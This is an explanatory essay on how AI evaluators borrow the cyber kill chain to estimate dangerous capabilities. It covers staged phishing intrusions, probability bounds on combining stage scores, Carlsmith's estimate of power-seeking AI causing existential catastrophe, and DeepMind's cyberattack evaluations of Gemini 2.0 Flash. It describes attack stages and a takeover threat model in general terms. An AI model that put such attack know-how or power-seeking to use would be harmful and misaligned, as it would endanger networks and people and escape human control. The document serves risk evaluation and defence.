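# Kill-chain decomposition in AI risk evaluations and where it misleads

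## What a kill chain is and why AI evaluators borrowed it

A kill chain is an ordered list of the stages an attacker must complete to reach a goal. The term comes from the United States military, where it covers the steps from spotting a target to checking the effects of a strike. Computer security specialists adopted it around 2011 to describe how intruders break into networks. More recently, evaluators who test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities have adopted it too. They take an outcome they fear, such as a cyberattack, a model copying itself to other computers or the making of a biological weapon, then split it into stages and test a model on each one. This practice is called decomposition. They then use the stage scores to estimate how likely the model is to cause the whole outcome, or to help a person do so.

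The reliability of that estimate depends partly on how the chain's purpose has changed. The US Air Force used the chain to plan its own attacks and network defenders used it to stop attacks by others, whereas AI evaluators use it to make predictions.

### The military kill chain

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, Chief of Staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. The Air Force later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, dates the six-step process to the late 1990s and says it had hardly changed about two decades later.

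Finding a target means noticing it, and fixing it means establishing exactly where it is, for instance by comparing a new photograph with older ones that show landmarks at known positions. Observers then track it. The step called "target" means choosing a suitable weapon. Engaging is the strike itself, and assessing is checking what the strike did. During the air war over Kosovo in 1999, U-2 reconnaissance aircraft sent images to California, where analysts studied them and forwarded the results to an operations centre in Italy. Commanders there decided whether to strike and passed the details to aircraft already near the target. The sequence sometimes took as little as 12 minutes.

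Doing one step of a kill chain well achieves nothing unless the other steps follow. General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said that "no target ever died in the collection process" because he thought the intelligence staff had cared too much about gathering images and too little about using them.

### Lockheed Martin's seven stages

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the US arms company Lockheed Martin noted that the Air Force had used its own kill chain to find gaps in its surveillance and to decide which systems to develop first. They set out instead to describe the enemy's chain, so that a defender could interrupt it.

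Hutchins and colleagues were concerned with "advanced persistent threats", well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal economic or military secrets. *Cybersecurity in practice* (Muller, 2024), a study based on fieldwork in security organisations, reports that most defenders had until then patched flaws and updated antivirus software to recognise known malicious code, with little thought for who was attacking or why. Hutchins and colleagues objected that this response mostly began after the intruder was inside.

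Their case study serves as a running example. On 3 March 2009, Lockheed Martin's incident response team found a suspicious attachment in an email about an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) conference. The seven stages apply to this case as follows.

1. Reconnaissance: the attackers research and choose their targets. Here they picked five people, and copied a document from the AIAA's public website to use as bait.
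2. Weaponisation: they combine an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with a program for remote access, and pack both into an innocent-looking file. This one was a PDF. The exploit relied on a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had made public twelve days earlier and had not yet patched.
3. Delivery: they send the file. The email came from a Yahoo account in the name of someone who really worked for the AIAA.
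4. Exploitation: the attackers' code runs on the victim's machine. Opening the PDF would have set it off, while the genuine AIAA document appeared on the screen.
5. Installation: the code puts a backdoor on the machine, so that the attackers keep their access. The files would have gone into the Internet Explorer folder under names that looked as if they belonged there.
6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts a server that the attackers run, and from then on they can operate the machine by hand. This backdoor would have used ordinary web requests.
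7. Actions on objectives: the attackers do what they came for, usually copying out data. Lockheed Martin's defences stopped the attack before this stage.

The attackers need every stage, so Hutchins and colleagues conclude that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". The attack fails if the recipient reports the email, if Acrobat has been patched, or if a firewall blocks the attackers' server. To show companies where they had no defence, the three drew up a grid with the seven stages down one side and six kinds of response (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy) across the top.

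The same group tried again the next day. This email was about a missile defence conference and went to different recipients, but the sender's address, the exploit and the backdoor installer were the same, which let the team block it. On 23 March the group sent a third email from a new address, with the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file attached. The file contained a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to both the software's maker and the defenders. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and released a patch in May. But the attackers had used the same backdoor and reached their webmail through the same internet address as on 4 March, and the team stopped this attempt at delivery too.

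Hutchins and colleagues recognise that a block may not last. They describe a series of attempts in which attackers changed how they packed and delivered their file, and so got round defences that had worked at those two stages three months before. Only a defence at another stage stopped them. The paper advises defending many stages and updating the defences after every attempt, so that attackers have to do the work of changing everything at once.

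### MITRE ATT&CK

*Adversary Models*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, points out that a defender can use the seven stages of a kill chain to work out how far an attack has got, but not exactly what the attacker did. For that detail, most of the industry now uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE, a US non-profit, built in 2013 and released in 2015.

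*MITRE ATT&CK®* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains how MITRE groups techniques under tactics. A tactic is the reason for an action, and a technique is the way of carrying it out. In the AIAA example, getting into the network is a tactic, which MITRE calls Initial Access, and emailing a malicious attachment is one technique for it. One technique can serve several tactics. The first public version of ATT&CK had 96 techniques under 9 tactics, and by April 2026 the version for company networks had 222 under 15.

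MITRE's catalogue does not work as a kill chain, although it looks like a longer one because the tactics are displayed as columns, from Reconnaissance on the left to Impact on the right. *What Is MITRE ATT&CK®?*, a guide from the technology company F5, cautions that not every attack uses all the tactics or uses them in the order shown. For example, an attacker may look around the network, steal a password, move to another machine and look around again.

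The catalogue is also incomplete. MITRE compiles it from observed behaviour, and Strom and colleagues warn against treating it as a checklist. In one of their examples, an intruder can learn how a network is set up by running ipconfig, a standard Windows command, or by using PowerShell, another Windows tool. A defender who watches only for ipconfig will miss the intruder who uses PowerShell. Evaluators who draw test tasks from the catalogue face the same problem, because a model that fails at one way of carrying out a technique may succeed at another, including one that no human attacker has been seen to use.

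### Criticisms from within cybersecurity

Security specialists have argued about the kill chain for most of its existence. In *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, Engel (2014) complained that six of the seven stages concern getting in, which takes relatively little time, while the seventh contains months of work and thousands of small steps. Engel also found the chain too focused on malware and the network's outer perimeter. Someone who enters through a remote-access connection may not need to use an exploit or install anything, and a malicious employee is already inside the network.

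Malone (2016), in *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, tried to repair the model by adding two chains of five stages each, one for moving through the network and one for tampering with the attackers' target system. Malone estimates that individual stages take from one second, for setting off the finished attack, up to three months, for studying the target system. Stages in the same list can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so the number of stages an attacker can complete is a poor measure of how close the attacker is to the goal.

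Another complaint is that the chain is linear. CrowdStrike's *What is the Cyber Kill Chain?*, a guide from a security company, describes attackers who skip or combine steps, especially in the first half of the chain. The Portland State notes also describe attackers who return to an earlier stage or work on several at once, and attacks through a supplier. Malone offered a spiral and a branching tree as alternatives. In AI evaluation, a route that skips or replaces stages the evaluator assumed were necessary is called a shortcut.

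Defenders of the model replied that its critics had misunderstood its use. In *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome*, Mason (2014), who had run incident response at General Electric, grants that the original chain suits outside attackers best and that its last stage is broad. But Mason argues that a security team can still use it to find gaps in its defenses, by listing which of its tools would detect an attacker at each stage. The team can also use it to analyze past incidents systematically and explain them to executives who know little about computers. Where the chain does not fit, the team can adapt it, for instance by splitting the last stage into smaller steps.

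This is a fair answer for defenders. A team can still use an incomplete chain to find gaps in its defenses, and can add what was missing after an incident that doesn't fit. The answer is much weaker for someone forecasting whether an attack can succeed. A missing route may make the forecast wrong, and there may be no incident to learn from until the harm has happened.

### What evaluators gain from testing in stages

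Evaluators accept this risk because they cannot try the worst outcomes for real, such as by releasing a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work or attacking a real company to see how far a model gets. They can often test individual stages safely. For something like the AIAA email, an evaluator could ask a model to write a convincing message to a fictional engineer. In separate tests, the model could look for a flaw in a document reader, or search for certain files on a machine that already has a backdoor. Such tests are cheap, and an evaluator can repeat them many times under the same conditions and compare models. Google DeepMind, among others, has adapted the cybersecurity chain for this purpose.

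Stage tests also make failures easier to diagnose. If a model attempts the whole attack and fails at weaponisation, the evaluator learns nothing about how it would have handled the five later stages. Hutchins and colleagues faced a similar problem when they blocked an email early, so they worked out what the rest of the attack would have been in case the next email got through.

Many of the cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking puzzles that a player solves by finding a hidden string of text. A program can check the answer, so marking takes little effort. A cyber range is a larger test environment that simulates a computer network for practising or testing attacks and defences. An evaluator can start the model partway through an attack on the range, or run an end-to-end test, in which one agent must go from the first stage to the final goal in a single run.

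An isolated score is the success rate on one stage when the tester sets up everything that comes before it. It supports fewer conclusions than observing the same stage in a real intrusion. When Lockheed Martin's analysts caught an intruder installing a backdoor, they could assume that the earlier stages had succeeded, since the intruder had got that far unaided. An isolated test doesn't show that the model could complete the earlier stages, because the tester did that work. Combining several isolated scores into an estimate for the whole outcome requires further assumptions about how the stages depend on one another.

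Scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the model. A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators run it inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. Elicitation means trying to get the model's best performance, for example with better instructions, more attempts or extra training. With a poor harness or little elicitation, the score will understate what the model can do.

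Some evaluators worry more about people using a model than about a model acting alone. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. This requires comparing human participants who have the model with those who don't, so it is slower and more expensive than a CTF.

### A broken link and a missing one

A defender can stop an attack by stopping any one stage. This rule doesn't carry over to evaluation, because a model that fails at one stage may still be able to cause the outcome. The rule works for defenders because they keep the stage blocked. Once a machine had Adobe's patch of 10 March 2009, the exploit in the first AIAA email no longer worked there, however skilled the sender. Defenders also keep watching, and can repair the defence when attackers find a way round it.

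An evaluator only observes that a link was missing in one model, on one date, with one level of elicitation, without doing anything to block that step. The next model may have the ability, or the same model may show it with a better harness. A person may also do that step themselves or buy a tool that does it. The evaluator's claim is also much broader than the defender's. Lockheed Martin's team had to protect one company's network, whereas a claim that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack covers every target and every route.

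The attackers of March 2009 show how quickly such an observation can go out of date. Their first two emails exploited a flaw that was already public. Anyone who concluded on 4 March that they had no access to zero-day exploits would have been wrong nineteen days later, when they sent an email that used one. The new exploit did not help them, because Lockheed Martin's defenses did not depend on the attackers lacking one, and the team could stop the email by other means.

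## How scores for separate stages combine into an estimate of risk

An evaluator who has tested a model on every stage of an attack still has to combine the scores into an estimate for the whole attack. The obvious way is to multiply them. If an attack has eight stages and the model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, the product is 0.8⁸, or 0.17, so about one attack in six would succeed. That estimate depends on assumptions that isolated tests cannot check, and the true success rate may be several times higher or close to zero.

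### The chain rule

Probability theory has an exact formula for a chain of any length, the chain rule. With three stages A, B and C it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Every factor after P(A) is a conditional rate, the success rate on a stage among runs in which the same agent completed the earlier stages itself. The product of all the factors always equals the share of runs that complete every stage, because each later rate counts only the runs that completed the stages before it. If 100 runs start, 60 complete A, 45 of those complete B and 9 of those complete C, the rates are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.20. Their product is 0.09, which matches the 9 runs in 100 that completed all three stages.

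An evaluator who uses isolated scores instead of the conditional rates assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that success at A doesn't change the chance of success at B. The evaluator also assumes that the tester's starting point for B is no better or worse than the one the agent would have created. In a test based on the AIAA email, a tester might tell the model which version of Acrobat the victim uses and ask for a working exploit. In a real attack, the model would have to identify the version and might get it wrong.

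To measure conditional rates, an evaluator must let one agent continue from stage to stage, as some have done in tests of self-replication. Few runs reach the later stages, so the evaluator has the least data on the stages closest to the harm. If every conditional rate in the eight-stage attack is 0.8, only about 21 runs in 100 reach the last stage.

### How much the scores leave open

Suppose a model attempts both stages in each of 100 runs and succeeds at stage A in 60 and at stage B in 50. The joint rate, the share of runs that succeed at both, is highest at 0.5, when all 50 successes at B occur in runs that succeeded at A. It is lowest at 0.1, when B succeeds in all 40 runs where A failed, which leaves only 10 runs where both succeed. If the stages are independent, it is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Among runs that succeed at A, the success rate at B could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 83%.

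For n stages with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the general bounds are:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all stages) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The upper bound is the lowest success rate of any single stage, since a chain cannot succeed more often than its least reliable stage. The lower bound applies when no run fails at more than one stage, so each failure stops a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

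If a model scores 0.8 on each of eight stages, its failure rates add up to 1.6. Every run could therefore include a failure, so the joint rate, the share of runs that pass all eight stages, can be anything from 0 to 0.8. Higher scores narrow the range. At 0.95 per stage, the joint rate is between 0.60 and 0.95, and it is 0.66 if the stages are independent. High scores on every stage are therefore much better evidence that a model can complete an attack than middling scores are that it cannot.

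A joint rate near the top of the range is likely when one factor decides whether the model succeeds at every stage. For example, a model might manage all eight stages on the 80% of networks that run software it handles well, and none on the rest. It would score 0.8 on each stage and 0.8 on the whole attack. Rates near the bottom arise when success at one stage makes another harder. An agent that finds its target quickly by scanning the whole network may alert the defenders, who then block its next move.

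The bounds assume that an agent does as well at each stage in a full run as it does in the isolated test. If it doesn't, the actual joint rate can fall outside the bounds. Two stages with isolated scores of 0.95 should give a joint rate of at least 0.90, but the actual rate is zero if the agent steals a password in the first stage and always loses it before the second stage, where it is needed.

### Failed handoffs and recovered mistakes

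Testing stages in isolation doesn't measure whether an agent can pass results from one stage to the next. The eight-stage attack has seven such handoffs, and if each works 90% of the time, the estimate falls from 0.17 to 0.08. Mistakes can also accumulate. An agent that records the wrong machine during reconnaissance may carry out several stages correctly against that machine before the error has any visible effect.

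Other features of a full run push the estimate up. If an agent has a 0.8 chance of passing each stage and can retry a failed stage once with the same chance, it passes each stage 96% of the time. Its chance of completing all eight is then 0.72, more than four times the original figure. A third try would raise it to 0.94. Retrying only helps if the agent can tell that it has failed and the failure hasn't ended the attack. An isolated test that stops at the first wrong answer doesn't show whether either condition holds.

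Multiplying stage scores also magnifies measurement errors. An evaluator who runs a stage 20 times and sees 16 successes records a score of 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.09. The true rate could plausibly be 0.7 or 0.9, and multiplying eight such stages would give 0.06 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. Chance errors at different stages will partly cancel out, but errors from poor elicitation will not, because a bad harness is likely to lower every score.

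### Repeated attempts and a second route

An attacker who fails can start again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For the eight-stage attack, p is 0.17, and the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 0.84. A model that fails on most attempts may therefore be very likely to succeed eventually, especially since an attacker can run many copies of it.

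If attempts fail for the same reason, ten of them may be much less likely to succeed than ten independent attempts. When an attack works on 17% of networks and never on the others, repeating it against one network leaves the chance of success at 0.17. The 2009 emails to Lockheed Martin were not independent attempts either, since the attackers reused the same backdoor. A failed attempt can also prevent later ones. If each failure carries a 50% risk that the defenders shut the attacker out for good, ten planned attempts with a 17% chance each give only a 0.29 chance of success.

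A second route can matter as much as repetition. Suppose a shortcut to the same goal needs only four stages, each with a success rate of 0.8, so its overall chance of success is 0.41. An attacker who can try both routes, with independent results, fails only if both fail, so the chance of success is 1 − (0.83 × 0.59) = 0.51. An evaluator who knew only the eight-stage route would have reported 0.17. Further testing of those eight stages would not have corrected the estimate, because their scores were already right and the error came from omitting the shortcut.

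### The weak link

Real scores are rarely equal across stages. Suppose a model scores 0.95 on seven stages and 0.05 on the eighth, which is the bottleneck. If the stages are independent, the model's chance of completing the chain is about 0.035. Perfect scores on the other seven stages would raise that chance only to 0.05, so a developer could reasonably treat the eighth stage as the main barrier to the attack.

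But if a person with a 0.9 chance of success does the weak stage, the total is 0.63, so the risk is 18 times higher although the model is the same. Buying a tool that does the job equally well would have the same effect. The figure of 0.035 measures only how often the model would succeed if it had to do everything itself. Developers' risk models for release decisions build on these same formulas, so their results can depend on whether they assume the model works alone or with help.

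Retries can also get an attacker past a weak stage. With fifty independent tries at that stage alone, the total is 0.64, slightly higher than with the person. Fifty independent tries are realistic when a failed try does the attacker little harm, as in looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, but not when each try is a suspicious email to the same engineer.

A score of zero needs care because it makes the whole product zero. If a model fails a stage in all of 20 independent runs, the result is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 0.14. With that rate and a success rate of 0.95 at each of the other seven stages, the probability of completing the whole attack would be nearly 0.10.

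### The multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters also multiply the probabilities of separate stages, usually using guesses instead of test scores. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that they should stop. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave each a probability of 50%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%, while Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied 25%.

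Yudkowsky blames such results on three errors. First, people fail to condition on earlier success. A candidate who has already won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, which should raise the odds for the fifth. Even forecasters who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. Second, people overlook alternative routes, although Yudkowsky doubts that this mattered much in Silver's case. Third, people prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing enough stages. Few cautious forecasters would have given probabilities as high as those implied by the market price in March, which were something like 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for then winning at the convention.

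One surprising election doesn't show that the original forecast was unreasonable. The entry *multiple stage fallacy* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, grants that a low probability may have been sensible in advance. The more likely mistake was to keep the last two stages at 50% even if Trump had passed the first four.

Yudkowsky also criticized Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, would work. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, pointing out that the estimate had used conditional probabilities and that no alternative route seemed likely enough to change it much. Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine vividly enough that earlier steps have succeeded, but argued that working through the steps is still better than guessing at a large and uncertain outcome. Businesses, for instance, estimate what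 share of people will pass each step towards a purchase, and Kaufman finds these estimates far better than a single overall guess.

Decomposition suits the business example partly because a company can count how many of its own customers reached each step and went on to the next, which gives it conditional rates. AI evaluators who score each stage in isolation have measurements, which is an advantage over Silver, but they haven't measured those conditional rates. Their scores may also cluster in the middle because test designers have little use for tasks that every model passes or every model fails, since such tasks don't distinguish between models.

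### Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

The longest-running dispute over the method concerns Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first made public in 2021. It estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. The estimate covers AI systems that can make plans, understand how power would help them and outperform the best humans at some important tasks, such as hacking or scientific research.

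Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety non-profit), gave his own figures for the same six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He chose them quickly and thought they were still too low.

| Premise, assuming all those above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
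| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

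Soares suspects that the 5% comes largely from the form of the argument. Someone who wants to appear reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%, which pushes the answer for n premises towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had also written a three-premise version, which again came to 5%, and had restated the case as a list of ways humanity might be fine. Soares objects that any one item on that list would be enough for safety, so moderate guesses push the chance of survival up, towards 63 in 64 for six items. A fairer check would list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. As an illustration, Soares gives a 50% chance of having at least 20 years to prepare, 75% of the technical problem being fairly easy, and 60% of a competent research culture, which together leave a 22.5% chance of survival.

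Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He warns that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, and that adding premises tends to lower the result. He also notes that catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, so the product is a lower bound. His estimate ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. But he also argues that a direct forecast, or one with very few premises, can hide how many separate things have to happen.

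In reply to Soares, Carlsmith added that some claims are true only if many conditions hold. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack should be tiny, and splitting it into parts is the right way to see why. On this view, forecasters need to choose the parts well and make any factor that links several stages a premise of its own. In Silver's case, that premise might have been whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. Soares accepted that some arguments depend on many conditions in this way, but not that Carlsmith's was one of them.

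The number of premises explains little of the gap between 5% and 69%, since both products use the same six. It does seem to have some effect, as Soares's own figures for the three-premise version came to 77%. Most of the gap comes from two premises, which concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether serious damage would grow into a complete loss of human power. Together they account for a factor of about five, out of a total difference of about thirteen. Soares argued that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to disempower humanity completely. Carlsmith was sympathetic and considered raising his 40% for that premise. The breakdown made this disagreement easier to find than the overall figures alone would have, even though neither of them could verify the product.

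### Attack trees and fault trees

A chain joins all its stages with "and", so an analyst who wants to include alternative routes also needs "or". *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a diagram that has both, with the attacker's goal at the top and ways of reaching it on the branches below. In its example, the goal is to open a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly, and any one of these is enough. Learning the combination by eavesdropping, however, requires the thief both to listen to a conversation and to get the owner to say the combination in it.

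The analyst gives each of the lowest items in an attack tree a value and works upwards. For cost, a set of required steps costs the sum of its parts, and a set of alternatives costs as much as the cheapest. Schneier supposes that the cheapest attack on a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the thief would switch to another method, presumably threats. Likewise, the cost of the weak link in an AI evaluation matters only up to the cost of the cheapest way round it.

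Engineers had used a similar diagram, the fault tree, since 1962, when Bell Laboratories developed it to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. It starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of failures that together would cause the accident. A fault tree can also show a common cause, one event that contributes to several branches, such as a power cut that disables both a pump and its backup.

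Such calculations can still produce answers that nobody trusts. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back safely came out unacceptably low. The result put NASA off quantitative risk analysis, and it relied on qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It has since made growing use of fault trees. An implausible product is a good reason to examine the assumptions behind it, but NASA also stopped making such calculations.

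Attack trees raise the problem of dependence in another form. In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when a value calculated from the bottom up stays the same however the tree is drawn. Minimum cost meets their conditions, but the probability of success does not, because two routes may share a stage. Suppose the eight-stage attack and the four-stage shortcut begin with the same two stages, so that a failure in either stage blocks both routes. The chance of success is 0.47, but an analyst who treated the routes as independent would get 0.51 by counting shared successes twice. Mauw and Oostdijk also treat an attack as a collection of components in no particular order. That is convenient for adding up costs, but a conditional rate depends on what the agent has already done.

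A tree's main weakness, like a chain's, is that it contains only the routes someone thought of. Schneier drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. Its users worried about the length of their encryption keys, although an attacker could more easily record what they typed. Schneier advises analysts to give a finished tree to someone else, who may add attacks they missed, and to repeat this over several months if necessary. They may still miss a route, and the calculation treats a missed route as having no chance of success.

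## Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework for cyber evaluations

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2025) proposes evaluating models by how much they could reduce an attacker's costs at each of the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain, instead of by success rate alone. The evaluator collects a "basket" of typical attacks, finds the stages that cost attackers most, tests a model on those stages, and combines the results into a "cost differential score". Google later based cyber tests for its release decisions on this work.

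### The cost-collapse argument

Rodriguez and colleagues complain that when a model does well on an existing test, such as a CTF about reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), a defender still doesn't know what to spend money on. They argue that the main danger from advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. Finding a zero-day flaw, for example, can take experts months of research, which has helped keep the most complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. If a model did much of that work, poorer groups could attempt the same attacks.

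If a stage accounts for a share s of an attack's cost, and a model cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction r, the cost of the whole attack falls by s × r. Halving the cost of a stage with a 36% share saves 18%, while making a stage with a 3% share free saves only 3%. An evaluator with limited time should therefore test the expensive stages first. The saving from one stage also can't exceed that stage's share, so an attacker who gets the 36% stage for free still has to pay the other 64%.

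The total cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its stages, not their product, so a model that is useless at one stage can still save an attacker money at the others. The evaluator also doesn't have to assume that the model works alone.

### Pricing the stages of past attacks

The basket takes its name from the way economists measure inflation, by pricing a typical set of goods. To fill it, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued across more than 20 countries. Many of their examples are modest. Attackers researched publicly known flaws, asked for more persuasive wording for fraudulent business emails, or wanted to install an Outlook plug-in silently. The researchers added incident records from Mandiant, Google's security firm, and a public database of major attacks. They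 favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven types:

- phishing, which tricks people into opening a file or giving away a password
- malware, such as ransomware and worms
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
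- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit

The researchers drew a first list of bottlenecks from Mandiant's records. To check it, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to review thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the WannaCry ransomware. Each expert received descriptions of what the attackers had done at every stage of two attacks, then estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI tools. Seven of the attacks had two reviewers each. The other six had one, and a second expert then commented on that reviewer's estimates.

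Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and defined a bottleneck as any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources. An attack can have several bottlenecks, and the thirteen attacks averaged between two and three.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
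| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

One attack, SolarWinds in 2020, has a large effect on these averages. Intruders hid code in an update to widely used network software and so reached thousands of organisations. Excluding this attack lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500, and their share of the total from 18% to 11%.

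The experts were also estimating the cost of repeating attacks when they already knew how those attacks had unfolded. Someone who knows which flaw the attackers used may underestimate how long it would take to find. All thirteen attacks got far enough to become famous, so the survey contains little evidence about the stages at which other attackers gave up. Converting skill into salary also assumes that any attacker can buy expertise, but a small criminal group may be unable to hire a first-rate exploit developer at any price. For that group, the dollar figure greatly understates how much a model with the same skill would help.

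### Gemini 2.0 Flash and the fifty challenges

For the tests, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 CTFs from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that develops security tests for AI. The challenges were unpublished, so their solutions were unlikely to be in a model's training data. In some challenges, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. Others tested whether it could avoid detection or reach a broader goal in a small simulated network.

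The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using their own harness and one from Pattern Labs. The model received a goal, some details of the environment and instructions for its tools, and could run up to 30 shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), one at a time. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both "strawman" tasks (which checked only that it could follow instructions), 4 of 8 easy tasks, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. Models released since do far better, so these figures now matter mainly as an example of how evaluators reason from scores.

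Rodriguez and colleagues also report the success rate for each of four skills, as a percentage without counts. If each challenge belongs to one skill, only one way of dividing the 50 challenges and 11 successes among the skills matches those percentages.

| Skill | Success rate | Implied count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% | 6 of 15 | 16–68% |
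| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Reconnaissance | 11% | 1 of 9 | 0–48% |
| Exploitation | 6% | 1 of 16 | 0–30% |

Many failures occurred because the model mistyped options, invented parameters, or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. On exploitation tasks, it often fell back on generic strategies. The researchers suggest that it did better on operational security tasks because they depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

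### From the scores to the verdict

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model lacked the skills to "enable breakthrough capabilities for threat actors", and that current frontier AI mainly adds speed and scale to attacks. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a summary for DeepMind's website, worded the conclusion more narrowly, limiting it to present-day models "in isolation". The conclusion was plausible in spring 2025, when a model that failed half of the easy tasks was unlikely to transform attacks. But it depended heavily on expert opinion, because the scores leave several gaps.

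The limit of 30 commands is one of them. A model that mistypes a command has to use another to correct it, so the limit most penalized a kind of error that Gemini 2.0 Flash often made. Real attackers have no such limit and can also start again. If each independent attempt at a hard challenge has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 98%.

Each skill was also tested with only a small number of challenges. One success in nine reconnaissance challenges is compatible with a true success rate of almost half, even if the nine were a fair sample of what reconnaissance involves. The difference between operational security and exploitation is probably not just chance, but the difference between operational security and reconnaissance could easily be.

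A larger problem is that the tests did not measure how much work a model saves an attacker, which the cost-collapse argument depends on. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed comparing the model's time with a person's and estimating how much expertise an attacker would still need, but they reported only success rates for a model working alone. If the model writes an exploit that fails because of one wrong parameter, it scores zero, even though an experienced attacker could correct the mistake in minutes and save days of work. Conversely, a model that solves a test puzzle may save an attacker no work on a real network where defenders are watching.

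The paper also omits the last step of its own method, reporting no cost differential score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Instead, it provides a heat map of possible savings at each stage for six of the seven attack types, omitting cross-site scripting.

A rough calculation shows how much such a score would depend on the evaluator's choices. It assumes that a model's success rate at a skill equals the share of cost it saves at the matching stages, which nobody has shown. It applies the rate for operational security to installation and to command and control, applies the rates for reconnaissance and exploitation to the stages of the same names, and counts no savings elsewhere except at weaponisation. An attack becomes about 17% cheaper if weaponisation is given the 30% rate for malware development, but about 9% cheaper if it is given the 6% rate for exploitation, on the grounds that writing exploits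 is the hard part. An evaluator would then need to know how large a saving leads to noticeably more or worse attacks, and the paper gives no figure.

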